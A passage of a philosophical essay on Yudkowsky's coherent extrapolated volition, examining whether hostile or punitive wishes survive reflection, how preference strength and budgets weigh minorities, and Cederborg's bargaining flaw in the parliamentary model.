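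The evidence for Marshall's exception was stronger. Vidmar and Sarat scored people on how strongly they endorsed retribution. Support for the death penalty barely changed among high scorers and fell more among low scorers. Bohm, Clark and Aveni measured endorsement of retribution with eight statements and found the same pattern in two of their classes. Those classes had only 99 students in total, and the analysis covered only those who supported the death penalty, so it could easily have missed a small change among high scorers. Still, support fell more among low scorers in both experiments, even though the amounts of teaching were very different.

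Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross surveyed 500 people in northern California for a 1983 article, and asked whether their views on the death penalty would change if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. Most said they would not. For these people, deterrence was an argument for the death penalty but not the reason they supported it. CEV would correct the mistake about deterrence but leave the wish to punish.

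The wish for a particular punishment may be easier to change than the wish for a severe one. In the 1995 study, fewer students supported the death penalty if the alternative was a guaranteed life sentence without parole. In a poll quoted by Verdict, Americans preferred life imprisonment to death as the punishment for murder by 60 to 36 per cent. People who think only death is enough are harder to satisfy. The Death Penalty Project (2025), which campaigns against capital punishment, argued that evidence has undermined arguments based on deterrence and public opinion. It acknowledged that it is harder to challenge the claim that death serves a retributive purpose no prison term can.

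### What happened to the students afterwards

Two or three years after Bohm's course, his students' general opinions about the death penalty had returned almost to where they started. Bohm, Vogel and Maisto (1993), in *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion*, sent questionnaires to 120 of these students, and 88 per cent replied. The course had also changed how far they agreed with nine of eleven reasons for supporting or opposing the death penalty, but seven of those nine changes had disappeared. Bohm and Vogel (2004), in *More than ten years after*, surveyed former students again more than a decade after the course and found that support had risen slightly further.

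The rebound has at least two possible explanations, with opposite implications for CEV. If the students forgot what they had learned, a machine that modelled each person with perfect recall would prevent the rebound, and the opinion at the end of the course would be the better guide. But if the students had moved towards what they thought their teacher believed, and went back to their own view once they had left, the later opinion would be the better guide. They were also ten years older by then and had seen more of life, which is part of what Yudkowsky meant by growing up. Neither follow-up can separate forgetting from social pressure.

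### Evidence that the wrong person may die

Clarke and colleagues thought Marshall was too quick to say that facts could not move retributivists. A retributivist wants to execute the guilty because they are guilty, so she has reason to care whether courts convict the right people. Researchers had counted one exoneration for every five to seven executions in the United States. When Clarke and colleagues gave people an essay about innocent prisoners on death row, most reduced their support for the death penalty somewhat and a few reduced it a great deal. This was a small pilot study with a convenience sample, and it cannot show how much retributivists in particular changed, because Clarke and colleagues described many of the participants only as likely retributivists.

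Ellsworth and Ross had already found that about 46 per cent of death penalty supporters believed the state had executed innocent people. These people accepted the fact that Clarke and colleagues hoped would change supporters' minds, although they may have thought such cases were very rare.

Even if evidence about mistaken convictions weakens support for executions, the effect may not carry over to CEV, because it depends on courts making mistakes. A machine that could model everyone's mind in detail could probably identify murderers far more reliably than a jury, and a retributivist who knew this would lose one of her best reasons for restraint. Ruth, too, would be more confident in her wish about the robber if she were certain the police had the right man.

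### A weekend discussing crime

Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell designed the *deliberative poll* to find out what the public would think "if it thought more earnestly and had more information". In *Considered Opinions*, they objected that most people who answer an ordinary opinion poll have thought little about the question, whereas George Gallup had hoped such polls would recreate the New England town meeting on a national scale. The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in April 1994 and was about crime.

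Interviewers questioned 869 people, chosen at random from the electoral registers of almost all of Britain, and invited them to a weekend in a hotel, offering to cover their expenses and pay them £50. The 301 who came received a briefing booklet with arguments for and against the main proposals. Over about eleven hours of sessions, they talked in small groups with trained moderators, then questioned experts and politicians from the three main parties. At the end they filled in the same questionnaire they had answered when first interviewed, which included 49 policy items. The study had no randomly assigned control group, so the organisers could not rule out other causes of the changes they found.

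The Independent's *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions* reports that the share of participants who thought prison was an effective way of preventing crime fell from 57 per cent before a weekend of discussion to 38 per cent afterwards. Hough and Park (2002) found in *How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?* that participants became less punitive on many measures, though not all. They were less supportive of heavier sentences and more willing to reserve prison for high-risk offenders.

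People can stop believing that prison prevents crime and still want criminals to suffer just as much. Carl Tyler, who wrote to The Independent about the results, pointed out in *Deliberative polling involves ordinary citizens in democratic process* that the participants wanted fewer people in prison but tougher prisons. They still approved of capital punishment and thought that a life sentence should mean life. He called this a contradiction, but the views are consistent if participants had changed their minds about what prison achieves and not about what serious criminals deserve. A reader's letter is weak evidence, although it fits Hough and Park's finding that some punitive attitudes did not shift.

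Tyler suspected that conformity explained the changes. He mentioned Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, which showed that people will give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line if everyone else in the room gives it. If Tyler was right, the clause about growing up together could produce agreement through conformity, and people who conform will follow a group becoming harsher as readily as one becoming kinder.

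Campaigners still regard deliberation as promising. Clinks' *How voluntary sector organisations can influence Public Opinion on Crime* (2025), a review of the research, mainly recommends deliberative approaches. It is written for charities that want to make people less punitive, so it is a guide to what can soften opinion rather than a neutral prediction of what people would think after reflection.

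### Paying to punish people who cooperate

Laboratory games let researchers test whether people will pay for what they say in surveys they want for others. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Students played in groups of four, each starting every round with 20 tokens. Each token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the contributor. Each student therefore earned more by keeping the tokens, but if all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

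In one version, students could punish one another after seeing what everyone had contributed. Each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and nobody learned who had punished them.

As expected, students in every city punished people who contributed less than they did. Some also punished people who had contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues called *antisocial punishment*. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, students punished generous members as harshly as freeloaders.

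The prices give a rough idea of how hostile a student must be to punish someone. A student who cares only about how many tokens people end up with, and doesn't expect punishment to change anyone's behaviour, will spend one token to take three from someone only if she gives his earnings a weight of −1/3 or lower. That is about seventeen times the dislike in Martin's town. But the stakes were small, and some students may have hoped to make others contribute even more.

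Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was a likely motive in most cities. Across all the cities, students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They did not know who had punished them, so they may have taken revenge on generous members as the most likely culprits. Full knowledge would have spared innocent members, but it would also have shown each student whom to blame. Other possible motives are competitiveness, a taste for dominance, and resentment of people who make others look selfish. *Explaining Antisocial Punishment* describes how such findings led some researchers to reconsider how common spite is.

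The differences between cities support part of Yudkowsky's hope. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and benefit fraud. People who grow up with courts they trust may have less use for revenge. But this is a correlation across a few countries, and a single political explanation may be too simple. The economist Herbert Gintis noted that several countries with little antisocial punishment score highly for civil liberties and press freedom. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* pointed out that China scores poorly on such measures but had relatively little antisocial punishment.

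The game also shows that shared experience can increase the differences between societies as people respond to one another over time. Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen. With punishment, they ranged from 5.7 in Athens to 18 in Boston, so the gap between the most and least cooperative cities nearly doubled. Punishment raised Melbourne's average to 14.1, while Athens's fell from 6.4. The game lasted only ten rounds, which is nothing like fifty years of growing up together.

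### Which wishes seem fragile

Yudkowsky had in mind fifty years of growing up, but the people in these experiments had an hour with an essay, a weekend of discussion or 40 hours of classes. Most of the samples were small, and many consisted only of students. Nobody became wiser, calmer or more like the person they hoped to be. The death penalty tests also measured whether people wanted murderers to die, not whether they wished they could stop wanting it, which is the question Fred's case depended on.

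Forty hours of teaching reduced support for executions a little, mostly among people who scored low on retribution. Fifty years of teaching might persuade the rest of the low scorers but have little further effect, because the remaining supporters would be people whose reasons don't depend on the facts.

On this evidence, a wish to harm someone is fragile when it depends on a particular person's guilt, or when the harm is a means to something else, such as preventing crime, and the person wishing it learns that it does not work. A belief that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer seems much more stable, at least in people whose characters stay the same. Revenge and spite appear to vary by society, but Herrmann and colleagues did not test whether information or reflection reduces them.

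None of these experiments tested wishes about a neighbour's reading or religion, but the same distinction probably applies to them. Evidence about the novel's effects could change Ruth's wish if she thinks the novel will make her neighbour violent, but not if she thinks reading it is simply wrong.

Information can also weaken the wish for mercy. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* describes an experiment that gave each of 187 undergraduates information either for or against the death penalty. Initial opponents became significantly less opposed, while initial supporters did not change significantly. Full knowledge would include every detail of what murderers did to their victims, and might turn some opponents of execution into supporters.

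## Whether caring more should count for more

Some people will probably still want wrongdoers to suffer after learning the facts and thinking for a long time. How a machine built to Yudkowsky's 2004 design would respond depends on how much weight it gives their wish. Under his rule, muddled opposition lowers coherence less than clear opposition does, and coherence rises when people support their wishes "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy".

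A preference can be strong because of emotion or because of philosophy, and the rule gives extra weight to both kinds. Someone who was robbed an hour ago may be furious without having any theory of punishment, while Kant supported punishment because of a theory, without being angry at any particular murderer. The death penalty experiments suggested that the belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment is hard to change, so the wishes to punish that are most likely to survive extrapolation are also likely to count as settled philosophy.

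### What ten per cent can do

In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He gave no formula for weighing them, so the machine's builders would have to choose one. The table compares three invented formulas, each of which multiplies the strength of a person's wish by its clarity, which runs from 0 to 1, and adds up the results. The entries show how many times as strongly each member of the 10 per cent must feel as each member of the 60 per cent for the two groups to balance.

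| How strength counts | Both groups equally clear | The 60 per cent half as clear |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 6 times | 3 times |
| By its square root | 36 times | 9 times |
| In full, up to 5 times a mild wish | No strength is enough | 3 times |

All three formulas roughly fit what Yudkowsky wrote, but they would produce very different results for a small, frightened minority. His remark establishes only that strong, clear preferences can make up for some lack of numbers.

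He also wrote that the 10 per cent might "counter" the majority's preference, which is less than the 10 per cent getting their own way. If a majority mildly wants the machine to close a minority's temples and the minority strongly objects, the machine leaves the temples alone. But, as with the hated sect, it does not necessarily stop the majority from closing them by ordinary means.

### Why a ban is easier than a command

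Yudkowsky's lower standard for preventing things also depends on how much is being prevented. The narrower the range of possible futures that people want to avoid, the less agreement the machine needs, and the further removed from our present selves the people giving the warning may be. Steering everyone into a narrower range requires more agreement.

He gave the example of an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thought this might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes. The caution makes sense, since wrongly forbidding something usually removes one option, while wrongly requiring it can remove all the others.

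But a rule that makes it easier to prevent things than to bring them about also makes it easier to ban a narrow practice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the machine brings something about only if support is at least 4 times as strong as opposition, but prevents something if support for preventing it is at least 1.5 times as strong as opposition to preventing it. In Ruth's town, 400 people disapprove of the novel and would like its 100 readers to read an improving book instead. Each disapproving person's wish has a strength of 1. Each reader's objection to losing the novel has a strength of 2, as does each reader's objection to having to read the improving book.

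The total is 400 against 200 on both questions. The machine will stop the readers from reading the novel, because that requires only 300, but it will not make them read the improving book, because that would require 800. The rule protects people much better from having to do things than from having to stop doing them, and much meddling consists of wanting others to stop doing something.

This problem is hard to see in the cheesecake example because it treats humanity as a single "we" whose future selves warn its present self. When Ruth objects to the novel, her extrapolated self is warning about someone else's life.

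The readers might reply that they too are asking for a prohibition, one against the machine interfering with their reading. Yudkowsky did not explain how to decide which description counts. If the machine treated its own interference as the thing to prevent, the readers could easily block a ban. But farmers who keep hens in cages could block a ban on cages in the same way.

None of this was a firm part of the proposal by the time he released it. He had come to worry that a rule requiring compromise would be hard to remove, since people would have to compromise even over how to get rid of it. He wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the whole procedure. He therefore reclassified the rules about coherence and influence as "auxiliary dynamics", optional features of a world humanity might choose to live in. They could appear in the starting procedure only if they did not obstruct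 later improvements.

He also treated as optional the idea that the machine should set a small number of universal background rules and not manage the details of individual lives. That restriction would probably prevent more meddling than any threshold, because a ban on one novel looks like the kind of detail it would rule out. Because both features are optional, a large and passionate enough majority might be able to remove the protections in its way.

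### The activist and the hens

Arbital gives the best case for letting the strength of a preference count. An animal-rights activist might fear that a machine acting for all of humanity would ignore animals, since most people care little about them, and might conclude that she has to seize control of the project. Arbital argues that she doesn't have to, because few people would get much out of hurting animals once a superintelligence could supply whatever else they wanted, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should prevail.

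Suppose 2 per cent of people want farmers to stop caging hens, with a strength of 50 each, and the other 98 per cent prefer cheap eggs, with a strength of 0.5 each. For every hundred people, the preferences against caging add up to 100 and those for cheap eggs add up to 49, so a rule that added preferences by strength would end the caging. A majority vote would allow it to continue, and so would a rule that excluded external preferences, unless the hens' own preferences were counted.

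In Arbital's account, the activist would have to use some of her share of humanity's influence to protect hens this way, leaving her less for other things. Arbital draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *parliamentary model*, in which delegates for rival moral theories bargain and vote over what to do, and can use much of their limited influence on one decision that matters greatly under their theory. The activist might think it fairer to include animals in the extrapolation from the start, so that she could keep that influence. Arbital replies that other people may disagree, and that the programmers have no particular reason to listen to her rather than to them.

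A commenter on the page suggests that, to an altruist who adds up what happens to everyone, people's preferences about the world at large are "really important" and matter more than their preferences about their own lives. The activist's wishes for hens, for example, affect billions of animals, while her preferences about her own food affect only what she eats. Similarly, a hostile wish about how everyone should live can do far more damage than a wish about one's own house.

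The activist's success also depends on other people's indifference. In Arbital's "selfish bastards" scenario, the majority enjoys owning and hurting artificial people so much that this outweighs the minority's horror. The rule then protects the majority's pleasure for the same reason it protected the hens.

### Hare's fanatic

The philosopher R. M. Hare struggled for decades with the problem of a person who cares intensely about a terrible ideal. He held that if I say someone ought to do something, I must be willing to say the same about any situation with the same features, including one in which I am the person who suffers.

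The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains how Hare used this in 1963. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to put debtors in prison. B can simply decide to imprison A. But if B says that he *ought* to imprison A, he must accept that C ought to imprison him, which he is unlikely to want. The argument still applies if B has no debts, because he has to ask what he would accept in A's position.

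A few people might accept it. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008), a blog post, describes a Nazi so committed to the cause that he would prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be a Jew, and discusses whether Hare must say that this man makes no error. The 1963 version of Hare's theory did not show the "fanatic" to be in error. In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, Hare (1963) used a liberal's case against a fascist who overrides other people's interests for the sake of an ideal to show how far moral reasoning can go.

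From 1972, Hare tried to close the gap by treating an ideal as one more preference, whose moral weight depends only on how many people hold it and how intensely. Someone deciding what ought to happen must imagine being each person affected and give every preference the weight it has for whoever holds it. Letting his own ideal override other people's stronger preferences would be a kind of egoism. The fanatic's ideal can therefore prevail only if it is stronger than the victims' preferences against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a person as possible but improbable. Most real fanatics have not given proper weight to what they would want in their victims' place.

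That answer is plausible for one persecutor and one victim, but Chang's point about larger crowds applies here too. Suppose a victim's preference to live has a strength of 1,000, and 2,000 other people each have a preference of strength 1 that he die. None of the 2,000 would come close to accepting death in his place, so none is a fanatic in Hare's sense. But if someone imagined being each of the 2,001 people in turn and gave equal weight to equal preferences, the total would be 2,000 for killing him and 1,000 against, much as the weighted sum went against Martin.

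Hare's fanatic would also do well under Yudkowsky's rule. He has strong feelings and a settled philosophy, and he is consistent enough to apply his ideal to himself, so his wish is not muddled. If he would hold it in every future the machine considers, it also has little spread. Yudkowsky discounted muddled wishes so that a confused majority could not override a clear-headed minority, but that minority's wishes may not be decent.

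### Tom, Ann and the archangel

Hare faced a related difficulty in his reply to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, which Frey (1984) published in *Utility and Rights*. In the case he discusses, Tom intensely desires Ann, and she refuses him only because she would slightly prefer to wait. Everyone agrees that she has a right to refuse and that the law should protect her. But if equal preferences deserve equal weight, Tom's desire seems to outweigh her reluctance. His desire is at least partly about his own experience, so leaving out external preferences would not clearly solve the problem.

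Hare's solution was to divide moral thinking into two levels. At the *critical* level, an impartial thinker weighs everyone's preferences by their strength to choose general principles. At the *intuitive* level, people follow those principles in daily life and are extremely reluctant to break them. A principle that protects people's bodies against unwanted interference serves everyone's interests better than any alternative, even though it may frustrate the stronger desire in a particular case. Ann's right therefore still depends on the strength of preferences, but on everyone's preferences across all the cases the principle covers.

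This defence depends partly on human limitations. Hare admitted that only a perfect being, whom he called the archangel, could do critical thinking perfectly. People in Tom's position exaggerate their own desires and misread other people's, so they need firm rules. A machine that could model everybody's mind in detail would be much closer to the archangel, so it would have less need of a general rule to guard against its own errors and might compare Tom's and Ann's desires directly.

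A defender of Hare could answer that people also want to know in advance that nobody will overrule them, and that even an archangel would have to count this wish for security. That is a good reason to give Ann a right, but the right would still depend on enough people wanting security strongly enough, and it would be weakest for a minority whose security nobody else valued.

Hare did not settle whether external preferences belong in the calculation at all. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he left the question of which preferences to include as "unfinished business". If imagining that I am someone else means adopting all his preferences, I must adopt his wishes about his neighbours' sex lives or diets, even if he will never learn whether they come true. At other times Hare asked only for impartiality between people's *interests*, a narrower requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests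 ways to restrict the range, such as counting only a person's preferences about his own experiences. It adds that these choices are awkward for Hare because he wanted the logic of moral words alone to determine the theory.

### Telling the activist from the fanatic

A rule that counts only people's preferences about their own experiences would exclude both the fanatic's wish and the activist's. It is harder to exclude the fanatic's wish and keep the activist's, and no rule based only on how strong a preference is can do that reliably.

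Suppose a rule uses only how strongly and how clearly each person favours each option, not what the options are. In the activist's case, 2 per cent of people had wishes of strength 50 and 98 per cent had opposing wishes of strength 0.5. Imagine a sect that makes up 2 per cent of the population and believes God wants hens to suffer. Each member wants, with strength 50, to prevent anyone from sheltering hens. Everyone else mildly prefers, with strength 0.5, that people be free to shelter them. The numbers are the same, and the activists and the sect both want to prevent something, so a rule that chose the activists' option would also have to choose the sect's.

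The result can be different when the victims have a say. If the sect wanted to harm people instead of hens, those people would object very strongly. Suppose each of them objected with a strength of 90. If they made up 2 per cent of the population, they would outweigh the sect by 180 to 100, but if they made up only 1 per cent, they would lose by 90 to 100 unless others helped them. Counting strength therefore gives potential victims some protection, but less when there are fewer of them.

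The hens fare better under Hare's theory, because their own preferences would count whether or not any activist felt strongly about them. Hare thought that the word "I" does not imply that the speaker is human, so an impartial thinker should also imagine being a hen. The hens' preferences would oppose the sect's wishes and support the activist's. Coherent extrapolated volition extrapolates only humans, so how much the hens count depends on how many people care about them and how strongly.

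A different measure of strength may not help. In *The Moral Gap*, Hare's son John, also a philosopher, objected to relying on strength of desire. Moral Apologetics' *Summary of Chapter 5 of John Hare's The Moral Gap* explains that a desire is *central* only if the person finds its object important to her life as a whole, and that a desire can control many of her decisions without being central. Asking what she would sacrifice for it doesn't settle the matter either, because people can prefer one thing to another in too many different ways.

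Weighting preferences by centrality would give less weight to a craving that someone gives in to every day but doesn't think important. It might also reduce the weight of Ruth's wish about the novel, which isn't central to her life. But the activist and the fanatic may both have built their lives around their causes. A rule that distinguishes between them has to depend on what they want, why they want it or who would bear the consequences.

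### Making people pay for their say

The trade-off that Arbital attached to the activist's influence suggests another approach, giving everyone a fixed budget. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss such a proposal for democratic voting. Each person receives the same total voting power and may divide it as she likes among the decisions that affect her interests, so a larger vote on one decision means smaller votes on others.

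Suppose every person in Ruth's town has 100 points and the machine follows whichever side puts more points on each question. Ruth can put 40 points toward stopping her neighbour from reading the novel, but then she has only 60 left for her commute, her knee and everything else in her own life. Under a simple sum, she could have disapproved without giving up any influence over those things. Many casual meddlers would probably lose interest once they had to make that trade.

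The budget also limits each person's influence, because a fanatic cannot spend more than 100 points, however much he hates someone. Scaling everyone's utility from 0 to 1, as in the sum for Prude and Lewd, sets a limit too, but it does not make anyone choose between control over other people's lives and control over his own.

A crowd can get round the limit even if each member uses only a few points. In Martin's town of 100 people, suppose the 99 who dislike him each spend two points on driving him out, for a total of 198. Martin could spend all 100 of his points on staying and still lose, with nothing left for his work, his health or his home, while each of his enemies would still have 98 points. Even 51 people spending two points each would be enough to drive him out.

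By the same arithmetic, if the activists are two people in a hundred and spend all their points on the hens, the other 98 can defeat them by spending just over two points each. The activists win only if the others are almost indifferent. Martin is likewise safe only if his neighbours dislike him too little to spend more than about one point each.

The budget also does not deter a true fanatic, who by Hare's definition is willing to sacrifice his own interests for his ideal and so will readily accept a loss of influence over his own life. The activist may be just as willing. Budgets separate people who care a lot from people who care a little, whatever they care about.

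Angell and Huseby reject budgets for a different reason. They argue that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend on how much it affects her interests compared with other people's, regardless of her votes on anything else. On their view, Martin would have far more say than his neighbours over whether he stays, without giving up his say over his work or his health. But the activist would have little say over the hens, unless a deep concern for animals counts as one of her own interests. If it does, Ruth could claim that her disapproval of the novel counts too.

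People could also disagree about how large each budget should be. The commenter on Arbital's page imagines Alice, who wants equal weight for every living person, Carol, who is rich and wants weight to depend on present influence, and Evelyn, who has many children and wants future people to count. The commenter adds that if the aim is to prevent a fight over the machine, people who could cause trouble may need enough influence to dissuade them. A powerful person with hostile wishes would then have a larger budget for pursuing those wishes than his victims had for stopping him.

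Even with equal budgets and no threats, a richer world would weaken the deterrent against spending points on preferences about other people's lives. Spending 40 points on the novel is a sacrifice for Ruth only while she needs those points for her commute and her knee. If a superintelligent machine could give everyone good health and a comfortable life using very few resources, people would need few points for themselves and could spend the rest on preferences about one another's lives.

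## How bargaining can reward those who want others harmed

Under a fixed budget, people who want influence over other people's lives have to give up some influence over their own. If they can also bargain, a hostile wish may bring them more influence than they started with, because others will make concessions to stop them from acting on it. This can happen under the parliamentary model, which Arbital expected to help the animal-rights activist.

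### A parliament of delegates

Nick Bostrom designed the model for one person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), he gave each theory delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is, and the person does what the delegates decide. In his example, someone gives egoism a probability of 90 per cent and utilitarianism 10 per cent. The egoist delegates get their way on most decisions, but the utilitarian delegates trade their influence on those for the decision they care about most. The person might live selfishly except for donating part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

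Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would have no reason to concede anything. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. An option with a tenth of the votes then seems to have a one-in-ten chance of winning, and the majority would make concessions to remove that risk. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this, so the person gets the compromises that a lottery would encourage without having to run one.

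Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They imagined Kira choosing her dinner with the help of 100 delegates. Forty represent a theory that counts only human welfare, and they want the pork pie she would enjoy most. The other 60 represent other theories and object strongly to pork, and ten of them also object strongly to clams. The delegates would probably settle on lentil curry because none of them object strongly to it, although it is the first choice of only a few. Newberry and Ord also argued that the model resists fanaticism, because a theory's number of delegates depends only on its probability. A theory on which every decision is enormously important therefore gets no extra influence.

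In 2016 Arbital suggested using the same procedure for CEV, with delegates representing people instead of theories. Each delegate expects that if nobody makes a deal, the AI will draw one vote at random and do whatever that person wants. This expectation is the *random-dictator baseline*, and a delegate will accept a deal only if it is better than this baseline for the person she represents.

### The fanatics and the heretics

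In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg, who writes on LessWrong about what goals an AI should have, found a serious flaw in this proposal. The paper assumes that the machine extrapolates everyone perfectly and that each delegate represents one person perfectly. The delegates vote once, on which AI to build next, because separate votes on separate questions could produce a loop like the one in Sen's theorem.

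A tiny number of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic, and they want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. The bargaining goes as follows:

1. The fanatics' delegates plan to vote for the maximum punishment, believing that even a few votes give it some chance of winning.
2. The heretics' delegates believe this too. A powerful AI could make the punishment so terrible that even a small chance of it outweighs everything else they want.
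3. The fanatics would exchange a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
4. Most of the heretics' delegates therefore agree to vote for the lesser punishment, and so do the fanatics'.
5. The lesser punishment gets the most votes, and the AI carries it out.

The lesser punishment has to be far milder than the worst the AI can devise, but it can still be horrific. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10^15 subjective years.

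We can work out when a heretic's delegate would agree. Let p be the fanatics' share of the votes. Suppose the future she prefers is worth 1 to her, the maximum punishment −M and the lesser punishment −L. Without a deal she expects (1 − p) − pM, so she accepts the lesser punishment if

L < pM − (1 − p)

If one person in a million is a fanatic and M is ten million, she will accept any L up to about 9, meaning a punishment nearly nine times as bad as her preferred future is good. The fanatics will agree if the lesser punishment gives them more than a millionth of the satisfaction they would get from the maximum one.

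The heretics are making concessions to avoid something that would not happen. If they agreed among themselves on a decent future and ignored the fanatics, that future would win almost every vote and the AI would bring it about. Bostrom kept the delegates ignorant of the real voting rule to avoid the drawbacks of a lottery, but here that ignorance leads the heretics into a ruinous bargain.

The argument depends on M being enormous. If nothing could be more than 100 times as bad for a person as her preferred future is good, one fanatic in a million could extract almost nothing. Cederborg thought it very safe to assume that a clever AI could always imagine something far worse than the lesser punishment. That may be true, but people's dread might not keep growing in proportion to how bad the imagined punishments are.

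### A real wish, not a threat

In ordinary bargaining, someone may threaten to do harm that he would rather not do. Refusing to make concessions can discourage such threats. The fanatics, however, would vote for the maximum punishment even if they had no chance of getting anything in return, so delegates who push for it are representing them faithfully.

In the comments on the LessWrong post *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg discussed whether such people exist. The post's author suspected that apparent values such as "heretics deserve eternal torture in hell" largely come from competition for status and may be errors, but would not want to rely on this. Cederborg replied that people had written long, private diary entries about whether they themselves deserved hell, taking for granted that heretics did. He acknowledged that a diarist might expect someone to read the diary,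 or might be working himself into a state in which his remorse looked sincere. The death penalty experiments suggest that beliefs about what people deserve can be hard to change, but did not test anything as extreme as a wish for eternal torture.

The parliament rewards people who want to do terrible harm but will settle for something else, so some fanatics would gain nothing from it. In the same discussion, Cederborg described a religious group with a sacred rule against compromise. Its delegates would never make a deal, so the AI would ignore them unless the other delegates were deadlocked. Someone who wanted the exact opposite of what everyone else wanted would have the same problem, since any deal that made others better off would make him worse off.

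This also explains why Newberry and Ord's argument about fanaticism does not protect the heretics. A delegate cannot gain influence by caring strongly about the result, but she can gain it if other people are terrified of what she would do. Cederborg later pointed out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that moral theories seldom call for hurting one another, whereas in a population of billions some people certainly want to hurt others. Bostrom's model was therefore much safer for its original purpose.

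### Yudkowsky's calculation

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital. He supposed that 1 per cent of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to each of the other 99 per cent and getting nothing is worth 0, the random-dictator baseline is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

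This is less than 0, so the 99 per cent would give up the entire future to avoid it. Yudkowsky called this result more than sufficient reason not to start from a random-dictator baseline.

A smaller group could still take a great deal. If a fraction p of people want hell, and hell is H times as bad as heaven is good, the others would give up as much as p(1 + H) of the future, or all of it if that exceeds 1. With H at 100, 0.5 per cent of the population could take about half of everything, and 0.1 per cent could take about a tenth. A group that only wanted everyone else to have nothing would have an H of 0 and could take no more than its own share. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that people get more power the more harm they want to inflict.

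### A share of resources instead of a chance to rule

If harm scales with resources, giving everyone an equal share of the world's resources when bargaining fails would be no safer than giving everyone an equal chance to rule. With Yudkowsky's numbers, the people who want hell would control 1 per cent of the resources and could do a hundredth of the damage, worth −1 to the others. The others would get 0.99 from their own share, so their total would still be −0.01. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, noted a similar equivalence for charitable donations. If value rises in proportion to money, a share of the money is as good by each moral theory's standards as the same percentage chance of getting all of it.

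The result changes if harm does not scale with resources. Suppose 1 per cent of a superintelligent machine's resources could torment everyone alive. Equal shares would then be far worse than the lottery, because the torment would be certain and the total would be about −99. If people could use their shares only within their own territory, and nobody else could be forced into that territory, the others would keep their 0.99. But cruel people could still create new victims there, and anyone who cared about those victims would make concessions to save them.

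*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, gives an example in which a baseline of equal shares leads to a good result. Jane is torn between a theory that she should help create as many happy people as possible and a theory that creating people is gravely wrong. If she divides her savings equally between them, one half pays for an extra birth and the other half prevents one, so she achieves nothing. Representatives of both theories would rather she bought bed nets to protect children from malaria, so they can agree on that. The two sides' spending cancels pound for pound in this example, whereas in Yudkowsky's case a pound spent on hell cancels a hundred pounds spent on heaven.

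### Five people, one cake and a sadist

A reviewer of Cederborg's 2023 post thought the problem would also arise with five people, cake and spanking, if one of the five was a sadist. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a cake has five pieces, each worth 1 to whoever eats it. Four of the people want to share it equally among all five. The fifth, Sid, wants to keep the whole cake and spank the others. Each spanking is worth −10 to its victim, and giving all four is worth 6 to Sid.

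If the group draws one person at random to decide, each of the four expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2. Sid expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. The four would rather let him have the whole cake than take that risk, even if he also gave each of them a slap that lowered their utility by 1.

Bostrom's model doesn't determine which deal they make. To pick one, economists often use the *Nash bargaining solution*, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt applied to moral uncertainty. With equal weights, this is the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the baseline. Here Sid gets 4.36 pieces, each of the others gets 0.16, and nobody is spanked. The table compares Sid with a fifth person who would keep the whole cake but has no wish to spank anyone.

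| What happens without a deal | Pieces for a greedy fifth person | Pieces for Sid |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five, drawn at random, decides everything | 1.8 | 4.36 |
| There is no cake and no spanking | 1 | 1 |

The greedy person gets more than an equal share because he would take everything if he were drawn, while the others would share. Sid's cruelty more than doubles that. With the second baseline, nobody gains by being greedy or cruel.

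### Baselines without the threat

One way to remove the fanatics' power is to tell the delegates truthfully that the option with the most votes wins. But a narrow majority could again harm everyone else, which Bostrom wanted to prevent.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list other possible baselines. In one, each party expects the available outcome it considers worst, which would make the threat larger. In another, nothing is done. This works well for the cake, but they warn that a party with little to gain from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position, and someone who would be content with no AI at all can demand a great deal in return for agreeing.

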